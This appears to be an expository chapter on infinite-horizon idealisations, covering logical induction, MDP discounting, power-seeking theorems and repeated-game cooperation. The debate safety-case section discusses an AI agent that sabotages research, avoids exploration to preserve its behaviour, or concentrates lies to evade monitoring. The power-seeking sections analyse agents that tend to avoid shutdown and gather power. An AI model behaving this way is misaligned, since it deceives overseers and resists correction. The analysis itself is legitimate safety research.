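AIXI has unlimited time to calculate, but a real reasoner is often uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of π. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so every provable statement has probability 1. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

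*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can earn unlimited profits from it. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows at most as a power of the number of days.

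Suppose that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s, without any pattern a quick calculation could find. If the reasoner kept pricing the statement "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for each digit, a trader who bought every share would earn 5 cents on average and become arbitrarily rich. So the prices can't stay at 5 cents forever. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor learns suitable frequencies for statements that look random, and picks up simple patterns among provable statements, often long before it could check them. It also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

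The criterion forbids only unlimited profits. A reasoner could lose a million dollars to a trader who earns 5 cents a share on 20 million shares, then correct its prices and still meet the criterion. As with Geyer's estimator, behaviour over any finite period can be arbitrary. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

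### Whether to start with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, uses the history of computer chess to defend the study of unbounded agents. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line to its end, and estimated that it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The program was useless in practice, but it cleared up Poe's confusion about what a chess-playing machine would have to do. Yudkowsky argues that someone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computation does not yet understand it, and that faster computers won't help.

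Chess supports him fairly well, because Shannon's practical proposal kept the structure of the perfect one. It searched a few moves ahead and then estimated who was winning, instead of searching to the end of the game. The theorem about destroyed agents also supports him. It applies however much computing power an agent has, so better hardware cannot solve the problem of exploring safely.

It is less clear that an unbounded design is a good starting point for a bounded one. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian doubt it in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), though they say their belief is unproven. They look instead for the best program a given machine can run, which may be nothing like a shortened version of the perfect calculation. Sterkenburg objects that the ideal gives no guidance on which approximations work better in the short run. He thinks researchers learn more by asking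 which assumptions a learning method makes and what data suit those assumptions.

An unbounded agent can also lack a feature that matters in every bounded one, much as the spheres in Lanford's gas lose their plane of contact when they shrink to points. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't represent a world that contains another AIXI. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that assuming an agent knows all logical facts leads to contradictions when its environment contains a description of the agent, for example when other players try to predict its choice.

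Oesterheld and colleagues replace the assumption of unlimited computation with a requirement that bounded agents can meet. The agent considers hypotheses that an efficient program can compute, each of which recommends actions and predicts a reward. It must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the reward they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues also characterise the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they interact. Their theory still assumes an unlimited future. An agent can safely keep testing forever only if no single test can end the process, so the theory suits repeated bets better than choices that could destroy the agent.

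### An asymptotic guarantee in a safety case

Some researchers hope to use a long-run guarantee in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a real AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins.

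Debate can let a judge check work that is too long to follow. Suppose one system gives a false total for a list of a million numbers. Its opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. At least one must be false, or they won't add up to the claimed total. The opponent picks a false one and repeats the question for that half. After 20 rounds, a single number is left for the judge to look up. If the opponent plays perfectly, the false answer always loses, so the best strategy is to give the true total.

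*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls an argument of this form an asymptotic guarantee. Under such a guarantee, high performance in training implies that the system is at least approximately aligned, which here means mostly honest. The guarantee applies to a trained system only if training has come close enough to the best strategy. In the example, an opponent with a 95% chance of picking a false half in each round will trace the error in only 36% of debates. The false answer would then win more often than it lost, so further training against that opponent would reinforce it.

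Whether training gets close enough depends partly on exploration. A system that never tries the honest answer to some kind of question can't learn that this answer wins, and a system might deliberately avoid trying it to preserve its current behaviour. The honest side must also find the flaw in a false argument with its available computation. It can do this for sums, but a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

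A system that performs well in training might become less honest on new kinds of work, so the plan is to continue training it during deployment. Some errors would remain, so the case also requires a setting that tolerates them. Suppose one answer in a thousand is false, and harm requires ten false answers in the same batch of a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten false answers in a given batch is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But a system that chose when to lie could keep the same average over 10,000 answers while putting all ten false ones in one batch. An average error rate does not rule this out, just as Solomonoff's bound does not determine when errors occur.

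Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests that give a model what looks like a safe opportunity to misbehave, and studies of its internal workings. That evidence would come from the trained system itself, so it wouldn't depend on how close training came to the optimum.

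## Planning over an infinite horizon

An agent that knows how its environment works doesn't need to explore, but it still has to compare endless streams of rewards. Theorists use several criteria for this, and these can rank the same two plans differently. A well-known set of theorems about power-seeking agents depends on which criterion is used, and some of the theorems hold only in the limit where the agent becomes infinitely patient.

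### Three ways to value an endless future

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

Suppose an agent can start now, which earns 1 per step forever, or wait, which earns nothing for 100 steps and then 1.1 per step forever. Both totals are infinite, so adding up the rewards doesn't show which option is better. With a discount factor γ below 1, starting now is worth 1/(1 − γ) and waiting is worth 1.1γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ).

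| Discount factor | Value of starting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10,891 |

Waiting is better if γ exceeds about 0.99905. An agent that instead counts the next H rewards equally compares H with 1.1(H − 100), so it waits if H exceeds 1,100. Designers of planning algorithms often treat 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps a discounted agent looks ahead. By that measure, a factor of 0.99905 corresponds to about 1,050 steps, which is close to the threshold of 1,100.

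The average criterion ranks policies by their long-run reward per step, which is 1 for starting now and 1.1 for waiting. But a policy that idles for a million steps before earning 1.1 per step also averages 1.1, because reward lost over any finite number of steps doesn't affect the long-run average. Palacios's doubts about infinite-time averages in physics apply here too, since every agent acts for only a finite time.

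A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. In the example, waiting 100 steps is Blackwell optimal but waiting a million is not, because the shorter wait has a higher value at every γ below 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best long-run average reward, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy with the best average may not be Blackwell optimal.

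*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a discount factor above which any optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. The criterion therefore describes agents with finite patience, provided their discount factor is above this threshold. No discount factor below 1 is high enough for every problem, so the convergence is pointwise over problems. If the wait in the example lasts 10,000 steps instead of 100, the threshold rises to about 0.99999, and a longer wait would raise it further.

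Choosing a discount factor extremely close to 1 causes rounding problems. At γ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 10¹², and standard 64-bit arithmetic can't represent differences below about 0.0001 in a number that large. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) therefore recommends a factor above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1. If the factor is too close, rounding can leave the planner with policies that are optimal only by a weaker criterion.

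### When finite plans approach the infinite one

For a fixed discount factor below 1, finite plans approach the infinite one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, all rewards after step H are together worth at most γᴴR/(1 − γ) at the start. Once this is smaller than the advantage of the best first action over the others, an agent that plans H steps ahead makes the same first choice as one that plans forever. In the waiting example with γ = 0.9999, the advantage is 891, so the two agents are guaranteed to make the same first choice from about H = 25,000, though they actually do so from H = 1,160.

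The agreement covers early choices only. If an agent without discounting could begin its wait at any time, it would never begin with 1,100 or fewer steps left. An agent with an endless future never reaches that final stretch. (End effects of this kind are more drastic in repeated games.)

Without discounting, the finite plans can also converge to a bad one. Suppose an account pays out only when it is closed, and closing it at step t pays 1 − 1/t. With H steps available, the best plan is to close it at step H. As H grows, the value of the best plan approaches 1, but the plans approach never closing the account, which pays nothing. Norton's stretched ellipsoids show the same mismatch, where a property of the finite cases tends to one value and the limit system has another. The example doesn't contradict the theorem about finite MDPs, because the state has to record the account's age, which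 requires infinitely many states.

### Staying on and switching off

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned part of it into theorems about MDPs.

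Suppose an agent chooses between "off", a single permanent state, and "on", which leads through one temporary state to a choice of three permanent states. Nobody knows the rewards, so we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. As γ tends to 1, only the permanent states matter. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "on" is optimal with probability 3/4. As γ tends to 0, the agent compares only the "off" state with the temporary state, so the probability that "on" is optimal is 1/2.

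For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability is exactly 1/2 + γ/4, which is already 0.725 at γ = 0.9. If the agent must pass through k states before reaching the permanent ones, the formula becomes 1/2 + γᵏ/4.

| Passing states | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

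The patient limit is therefore a good guide when the extra options are close, but not when they are far beyond the agent's effective horizon.

### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the highest total discounted reward the agent can obtain from there. They leave out the current state's reward and rescale the total so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. With evenly spread rewards, the passing state has a power of 3/4 and the "off" state a power of 1/2.

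The theorems don't require random rewards. For any reward function, one action "tends to be" optimal over another if it is optimal under at least as many of the possible reassignments of the function's rewards among the states. The theorems assume that the environment is finite and fully observed, and that the agent's policy is optimal.

One theorem holds for every discount factor, provided that every course of events available after one action has a counterpart after the other, under a relabelling that swaps pairs of states. The on/off example fails this condition, because "off" leads straight to a permanent state while "on" always passes through another state first. Such temporary differences don't matter in a second theorem, which depends only on where the agent can end up, but it covers only agents that maximise average reward. It implies that, for any given state, these agents tend to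 end up somewhere else. Since a shutdown state has no exit, they tend to avoid entering it at all.

The restriction to average reward matters. Suppose the five states after the choice have costs per step of 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million, in some order. At γ = 0.9, "off" is better in 66 of the 120 orders. In 60 of these, the passing state costs more than "off", and a single step there outweighs any later savings. In the other 6, the passing state costs less than "off", but all three permanent states cost more. "On" is better in 90 of the 120 orders, as in the limit, only when γ exceeds about 0.999999.

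Spreading the costs more widely reverses the tendency at any γ below 1. Although each reward function without ties has a sufficient discount factor, no single factor suffices for all of them. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the choice depends only on their relative sizes. Turner and colleagues left discount factors near 1 to future work, but conjectured that optimal agents with such factors tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

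Moving towards a state with more power need not be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has an example in which one route gives access to three lasting outcomes and the other to only two of them. The first has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a longer way to reach the two shared outcomes.

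### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They come close to a literal reading of their theorems, that trained agents will resist shutdown and seek power, when they write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But they also note that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents observe most real tasks only partially, and that some reassignments of rewards are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

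*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It instead assumes that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, survival is best in four of the six orders. In general, if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be matched with n settings of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

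This argument does not depend on an infinite future. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to what an agent sees at step 1,000 of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple. An early deep-learning method, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could redirect it to the others. A method that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns a higher reward than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally easier to redirect, and that the tendency should therefore grow with capability.

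The drawback of this generality is that the result depends almost entirely on counting outcomes. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also satisfies the condition, and it survives in Pac-Man two thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that reward changes a network during training, but the trained network need not have reward as its goal, a point Turner had argued earlier the same year. They list cases where the result is no cause for concern, including agents whose goals match human interests and agents that nobody can redirect.

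They conjecture that if a sequence of decision procedures approaches one with a tendency of this kind, then under mild conditions every procedure from some finite point on has it too. The on/off costs show that some condition is needed. An agent that counts T rewards equally gives the passing state a weight of 1/T, so T = 10 produces the same 66 orders in favour of "off" as γ = 0.9. For any larger T, more widely spread costs produce the same result, even though "on" wins for every set of distinct costs in the limit.

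### Counting states and counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how the designer divides the environment into states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with nine permanent states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. With independent random rewards, the probability that "on" is optimal in the patient limit falls from 3/4 to 1/4. Thorstad's own example is a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave.

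If the theorems predict behaviour, developers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If agents would instead recognise that Dreamland's states are similar and value them similarly, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and comparing one "off" state with three others shows little. A defender could reply that the alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that matter to many goals, while sheep-counting states do not. This is plausible, but it assumes something substantive about the agent's goals, and counting permutations was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

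Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what permutations of those values would favour. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her was not close to having the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one. The number of permutations is informative only if training could easily have produced the permuted values.

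This is the best objection to the literal reading, and it applies at every discount factor. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's 2023 extension addresses part of it by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They still have to make an assumption about which of these goals training would produce. Thorstad thinks capable models are unlikely to learn badly wrong goals, and cites GPT-4o's refusal to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. The refusal shows that the model understands the problem, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long sequence of actions.

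An agent that avoids shutdown also need not take control of the world. In the theorems, power is the ability to achieve goals, which even an agent that wanted to help people would seek. Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires something much stronger, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

### Random desires and finite decision trees

Philosophers have studied the same question without MDPs. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an agent randomly selected desires and uses decision theory to find which choices become more likely. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents may favour keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

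*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the related claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. The power-seeking theorems can't settle this, because an MDP's reward function stays the same throughout an agent's future. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In an MDP, an action promotes a goal only if it belongs to an optimal policy, but other accounts are possible.

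*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It replaces the endless future with finite decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome. Power is still a convergent goal in this setting, so the idea does not depend on an infinite horizon. But the paper also proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options without information about the agent's final goals.

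Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on its goals. For example, the first option might let the agent pick freely between two outcomes, while the second is a fair coin toss, after which the agent either picks freely among ten outcomes or has to accept a single fixed one. If each outcome independently satisfies the agent's goal with probability 0.9, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99 under the first option and 0.95 under the second. If the goal is harder and each outcome satisfies it with probability 0.1, the figures are 0.19 and 0.38, so the second option gives more power.

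Whatever an agent's goal, an option that would let it bring about any outcome it liked is at least as good as every other option. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than agents in ordinary situations. The chance of gaining such power is a better guide to when instrumental convergence applies than the discount factor alone, because it depends on what the agent could achieve.

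### Shorter horizons for learned models

The theorems also assume that the agent knows its environment. When it has to learn a model of the environment from limited data, planning less far ahead can produce better results, even when those results are judged over a long horizon.

Suppose that in the waiting example the agent has to estimate the later reward, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true reward is 0.9, waiting is a mistake. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9999 waits whenever its estimate exceeds 1.01, which happens 29% of the time. With γ = 0.99 it would almost never wait, because its estimate would have to exceed 2.7. But it would also fail to wait when the true reward is 1.1 and waiting is correct.

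Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the advantage of short horizons as protection against overfitting. They distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate policies from the one the planner uses, γ. If the rewards are known and no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward in any state, a planner with γ = 0 has only one candidate policy, whatever the environment's dynamics. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some dynamics, and the planner becomes more likely to choose one that only looks good in a small sample. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies are candidates once γ is high enough.

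In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs of this size and judged success at γ = 0.99. The planner learned each model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning factor rose with more data but averaged below 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead instead of a hundred. Each action in these MDPs led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice probably faded within a few steps. Planning only a few steps ahead would do much worse in an environment with a long wait before a large reward.

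A similar pattern appeared when the planner had an accurate simulator but too little time to explore it. On a benchmark where a simulated rover collects rocks, episodes lasted hundreds of steps, but an intermediate planning depth below 20 steps always gave the highest reward. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The accompanying error bound predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. For rewards between 0 and 1, planning with γ = 0.9 when performance is measured with γ = 0.99 has a worst-case loss of 90 under the bound, out of a maximum possible return of 100. The average losses in the experiments were below about 5. A 2016 follow-up, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari), identifies features of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss when the model is accurate.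 In the extreme case where actions don't affect the next state, looking ahead has no value.

Since the best horizon depends on the problem, an agent has to find it from data. Jiang and colleagues did this by cross-validation, which learns a model from part of the data and tests the resulting policy on a model learned from the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every sample size. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead chooses a separate horizon for each state, based on how quickly the model's errors accumulate around that state, and reports more efficient learning.

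These results also apply to the on/off example. With evenly spread rewards and ten passing states, an agent that plans with γ = 0.65 finds "on" optimal with probability 0.503, so it has almost no tendency to favour "on". As its data improve, the best planning factor rises towards the factor that defines success. If the latter is 0.99, the probability rises to 0.73. An agent with a poor model can therefore fail to show a tendency that it would show with a better one, and tests on agents with little data are a weak guide to how the same agents would behave with more.

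## Cooperation in finitely and infinitely repeated games

The power-seeking theorems describe one agent in an environment with fixed rules. When two agents affect each other's rewards, the prospect of endless rounds can change what they do in the first one. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will both defect, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

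### Retaliation without a last round

Repetition lets players punish each other. Under the grim strategy, a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor, which can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round. Against a grim opponent, cooperating forever yields a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

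Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching strategies. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if this remains true after every possible history of play, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. A pair of grim strategies meets this condition, because a player who expects permanent defection can't gain by cooperating.

Many less equal outcomes pass it too. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round, so they average 1.5 and 4. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, neither player gains by departing when δ is at least 0.85. The folk theorem generalises this example. For two players, take any pair of average payoffs that they could produce together and that gives each more than the other could hold them down to, which here is 1 per round. If δ is close enough to 1,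 some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein concede in the chapter *Repeated Games* of their 1994 textbook that the set of equilibria is so large that equilibrium loses predictive power as an idea. The theorem explains how selfish players can cooperate but doesn't predict that they will.

### Ten rounds or ten million

Suppose both players know round ten is the last. Both will defect in that round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. A defection in round nine then can't make round ten any worse, so both defect in round nine as well. This argument, called backward induction, reaches round one after nine steps. With ten million rounds it takes 9,999,999 steps, but the conclusion is the same.

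Threats that players would not want to carry out can't sustain cooperation either. If an equilibrium included any cooperation, there would be a last round in which someone cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round would gain by defecting instead and lose nothing later, since both players defect in all later rounds anyway. So in every Nash equilibrium of the finite game, both players defect in every round.

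The equilibrium payoff is therefore 1 per round in every finite game, so its limit is also 1, but the endless game also has equilibria with a payoff of 3 per round. As with Norton's ellipsoids, the limit property differs from what the limit system allows. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the endless game, but the cooperative equilibria are not limits of equilibria of the finite games.

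### Tolerating a small loss

In 1980 Roy Radner restored continuity by slightly relaxing the definition of equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε per round by switching strategies. Suppose both players follow the grim strategy for 100 rounds. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which earns 5 instead of 3. Defecting one round earlier gains 2 but loses 2 in the final round. A player can therefore gain at most 2 in total, or 0.02 per round. With ε = 0.02, cooperation throughout is an approximate equilibrium of the 100-round game. With ε = 0.001, the game must last at least 2,000 rounds.

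*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) discusses an objection to this definition, which is that a loss that is small on average can be large in total. Over ten million rounds, a tolerance of 0.02 per round would let a player give up 200,000. Chou and Geanakoplos therefore limited the total loss rather than the average. A total tolerance of 2 permits cooperation in games of any length, but it is not small at the end of the game, where a player who cooperates gives up 2 of the 5 available.

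A much smaller tolerance is enough if players can cooperate by degrees. Suppose each player may give any amount from 0 to 1 in each round, and each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In an exact equilibrium with a known last round, neither player gives anything. With a total tolerance of 0.01, both can give 0.01 in the last round. Both can then give 0.03 in the round before, because a player who keeps it gains 0.03 but loses the net 0.02 that the last round would have brought. The largest amount they can give triples with each step back from the end, so both can give the full amount in all but the last five rounds, however long the game is.

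### Threats that survive to the end

Some finite games need no tolerance at all. Let us add a third action, withdrawing, to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players withdraw, each earns 0.5, and if only one does, both earn nothing. A single round now has two equilibria, mutual defection and mutual withdrawal. Suppose the players cooperate until five rounds remain and then defect, but withdraw for the rest of the game if anyone defects early. A defection in the last cooperative round gains 2 and then costs 0.5 in each of five rounds, or 2.5 in total. The plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and pays an average of 2.9 over 100 rounds. As the game gets longer, the average approaches 3. (The idea comes from a 1985 paper by Benoît and Krishna.)

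In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite stretch followed by an end-game. Backward induction rules out cooperation if the end-game contains no threat, but the folk theorem holds if the threat is severe enough. When each player has at least two equilibrium payoffs in the single-round game, very long finite games and infinite games with very patient players allow the same average payoffs. These payoffs can still differ at a fixed discount factor.

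Infinite repetition isn't sufficient for cooperation either. In another of Benoît and Krishna's examples, mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each 2, a lone cooperator loses 3 and a lone defector gets x. The discount factor starts near 1 and declines towards one half. At one half, endless cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4. If x is 5, retaliation eventually stops deterring defection, and cooperation unravels backwards from that point, so defection is the only equilibrium. If x is 4, the same sequence of discount factors allows the full range of folk theorem outcomes. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the distinction between finite and infinite games is of limited use for telling where cooperation is possible.

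### Slight doubt about the opponent

Backward induction also assumes that each player is certain of the other's motives and reasoning. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a lack of this certainty can explain cooperation in a finite game.

Suppose you think your opponent follows the grim strategy with probability p and otherwise always defects. Over T rounds, following the grim strategy yourself beats always defecting if p exceeds 1/(2T − 3). The threshold is 5.9% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred. This calculation understates the case for cooperating, because a selfish opponent who knows you are unsure of their strategy has a reason to imitate the grim strategy until near the end. If the amount of uncertainty is fixed, players can cooperate in all but a final stretch whose length does not grow with the number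 of rounds.

The limits of increasing game length and vanishing doubt about the opponent don't commute. If the game gets longer while the doubt stays fixed, players can cooperate in nearly every round, but if the doubt shrinks to zero in a game of fixed length, they always defect in the limit. The first order seems more realistic for long games between real people, who are never completely certain about their opponents.

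Doubt also brings back the folk theorem's lack of predictive power. Benoît and Krishna prove that a single kind of doubt, about whether the other player cares about payoffs at all, can support every outcome in the theorem's range. This doubt needs to arise only near the end of the game, so they describe it as allowing for "senility".

### The horizon that players perceive

All these remedies keep the finite game and change something else. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues instead that a good model should represent a situation as the players perceive it. In *Repeated Games*, he applies this to experiments in which people play the prisoner's dilemma twenty times. He believes that they ignore the final round until it is close, and that the infinitely repeated game therefore models their reasoning better. He also likes the discontinuity between the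 finite and infinite games, because a known end can matter greatly, as in the last months of a presidency.

Osborne disagrees in the same chapter. He argues that the infinitely repeated game has so many equilibria that finding behaviour consistent with one of them proves little, and that it gives no insight into how behaviour in the finite game depends on its payoffs and length. He suspects that the mistake lies in backward induction rather than in the finite horizon. Benoît and Krishna add that the infinite model gives little reason to expect the late defections that experimenters usually see.

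On Rubinstein's view, the infinitely repeated game idealises how players perceive the game, not how long it lasts. The model could suit a ten-round game if nobody thought about the end, but might not suit a million-round game with a visible countdown. We therefore can't judge the size of the model's error from the number of rounds, and we need a separate account of when players start to notice the end. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, attempt a formal theory along these lines. They attribute the paradox to the standard number systems, which they think represent the perception of infinity badly, and replace them with an alternative set theory.

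Rubinstein's claim can be tested. If players ignore a known end until it is close, their early choices should match those of players who face no fixed end.

### Random and fixed endings in the laboratory

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) made this comparison with 390 UCLA students, who earned about $19 each on average. In half the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds, which equalled the expected number under the die. No two students met in more than one game. The table shows how often students cooperated from their fourth game onwards.

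| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 3/4 chance of continuing | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Fixed at four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, 1/2 chance of continuing | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Fixed at two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |

In single-round games, the cooperation rate was about 10%, so students in a known last round behaved much as they would in a game played only once. Students with a fixed ending cooperated less even in round one, which is evidence against Rubinstein's claim. But four rounds is a weak test of it, since the end is never far away. Backward induction also fits the results poorly, because a third of the students cooperated in the first of four rounds.

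The theory of infinitely repeated games applies to games with random endings, even when they are usually short, because no round is known to be the last. With a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, for example, only 0.3% of games last more than twenty rounds.

It even made a fairly precise prediction. Dal Bó used two payoff tables, for which the grim strategy sustains cooperation at discount factors of at least 0.54 and 0.45. The continuation probability was one half, so cooperation could be an equilibrium only under the second table. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first table and 19% under the second. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each subject play between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation declined to low levels with experience where it was not an equilibrium, but experienced subjects often failed to cooperate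 even where it was. So the equilibrium condition seems necessary for lasting cooperation in these games, but it is not sufficient.

### Defection creeps backwards

If practice is enough for people to learn backward induction, cooperation in finitely repeated games should decline with experience. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyses five of them and reports a new one with games of four or eight rounds. Subjects played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner, under payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder.

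They found that two kinds of learning had opposite effects on the averages. At first, many subjects switched between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on threshold strategies, which cooperate up to a chosen round as long as the partner does and defect from then on. This reduced early defections. But the best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round seven is to start in round six, so subjects moved their thresholds earlier. Once behaviour that didn't fit a threshold strategy had disappeared, the first defection came earlier with experience in every data set.

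The second process was slow. In the eight-round games, cooperation dropped after about round six at the beginning of the experiment and after round four or five at the end. With the easier payoffs, first-round cooperation rose during most of the experiment and levelled off near 90%. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to their subjects' behaviour and used it to simulate much longer experience. In the simulations, where conditions favoured cooperation, it kept declining but could remain substantial.

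Backward induction is therefore a theorem about rational players and also describes what play approaches as players gain experience. If defection moved back one round every twenty games, it would take 200 million games to reach the first round of a ten-million-round game. With unlimited practice at a game of fixed length, the thresholds would tend towards constant defection, but if the amount of practice were fixed and the games grew ever longer, players would cooperate in almost every round, much as they can in the infinitely repeated game.

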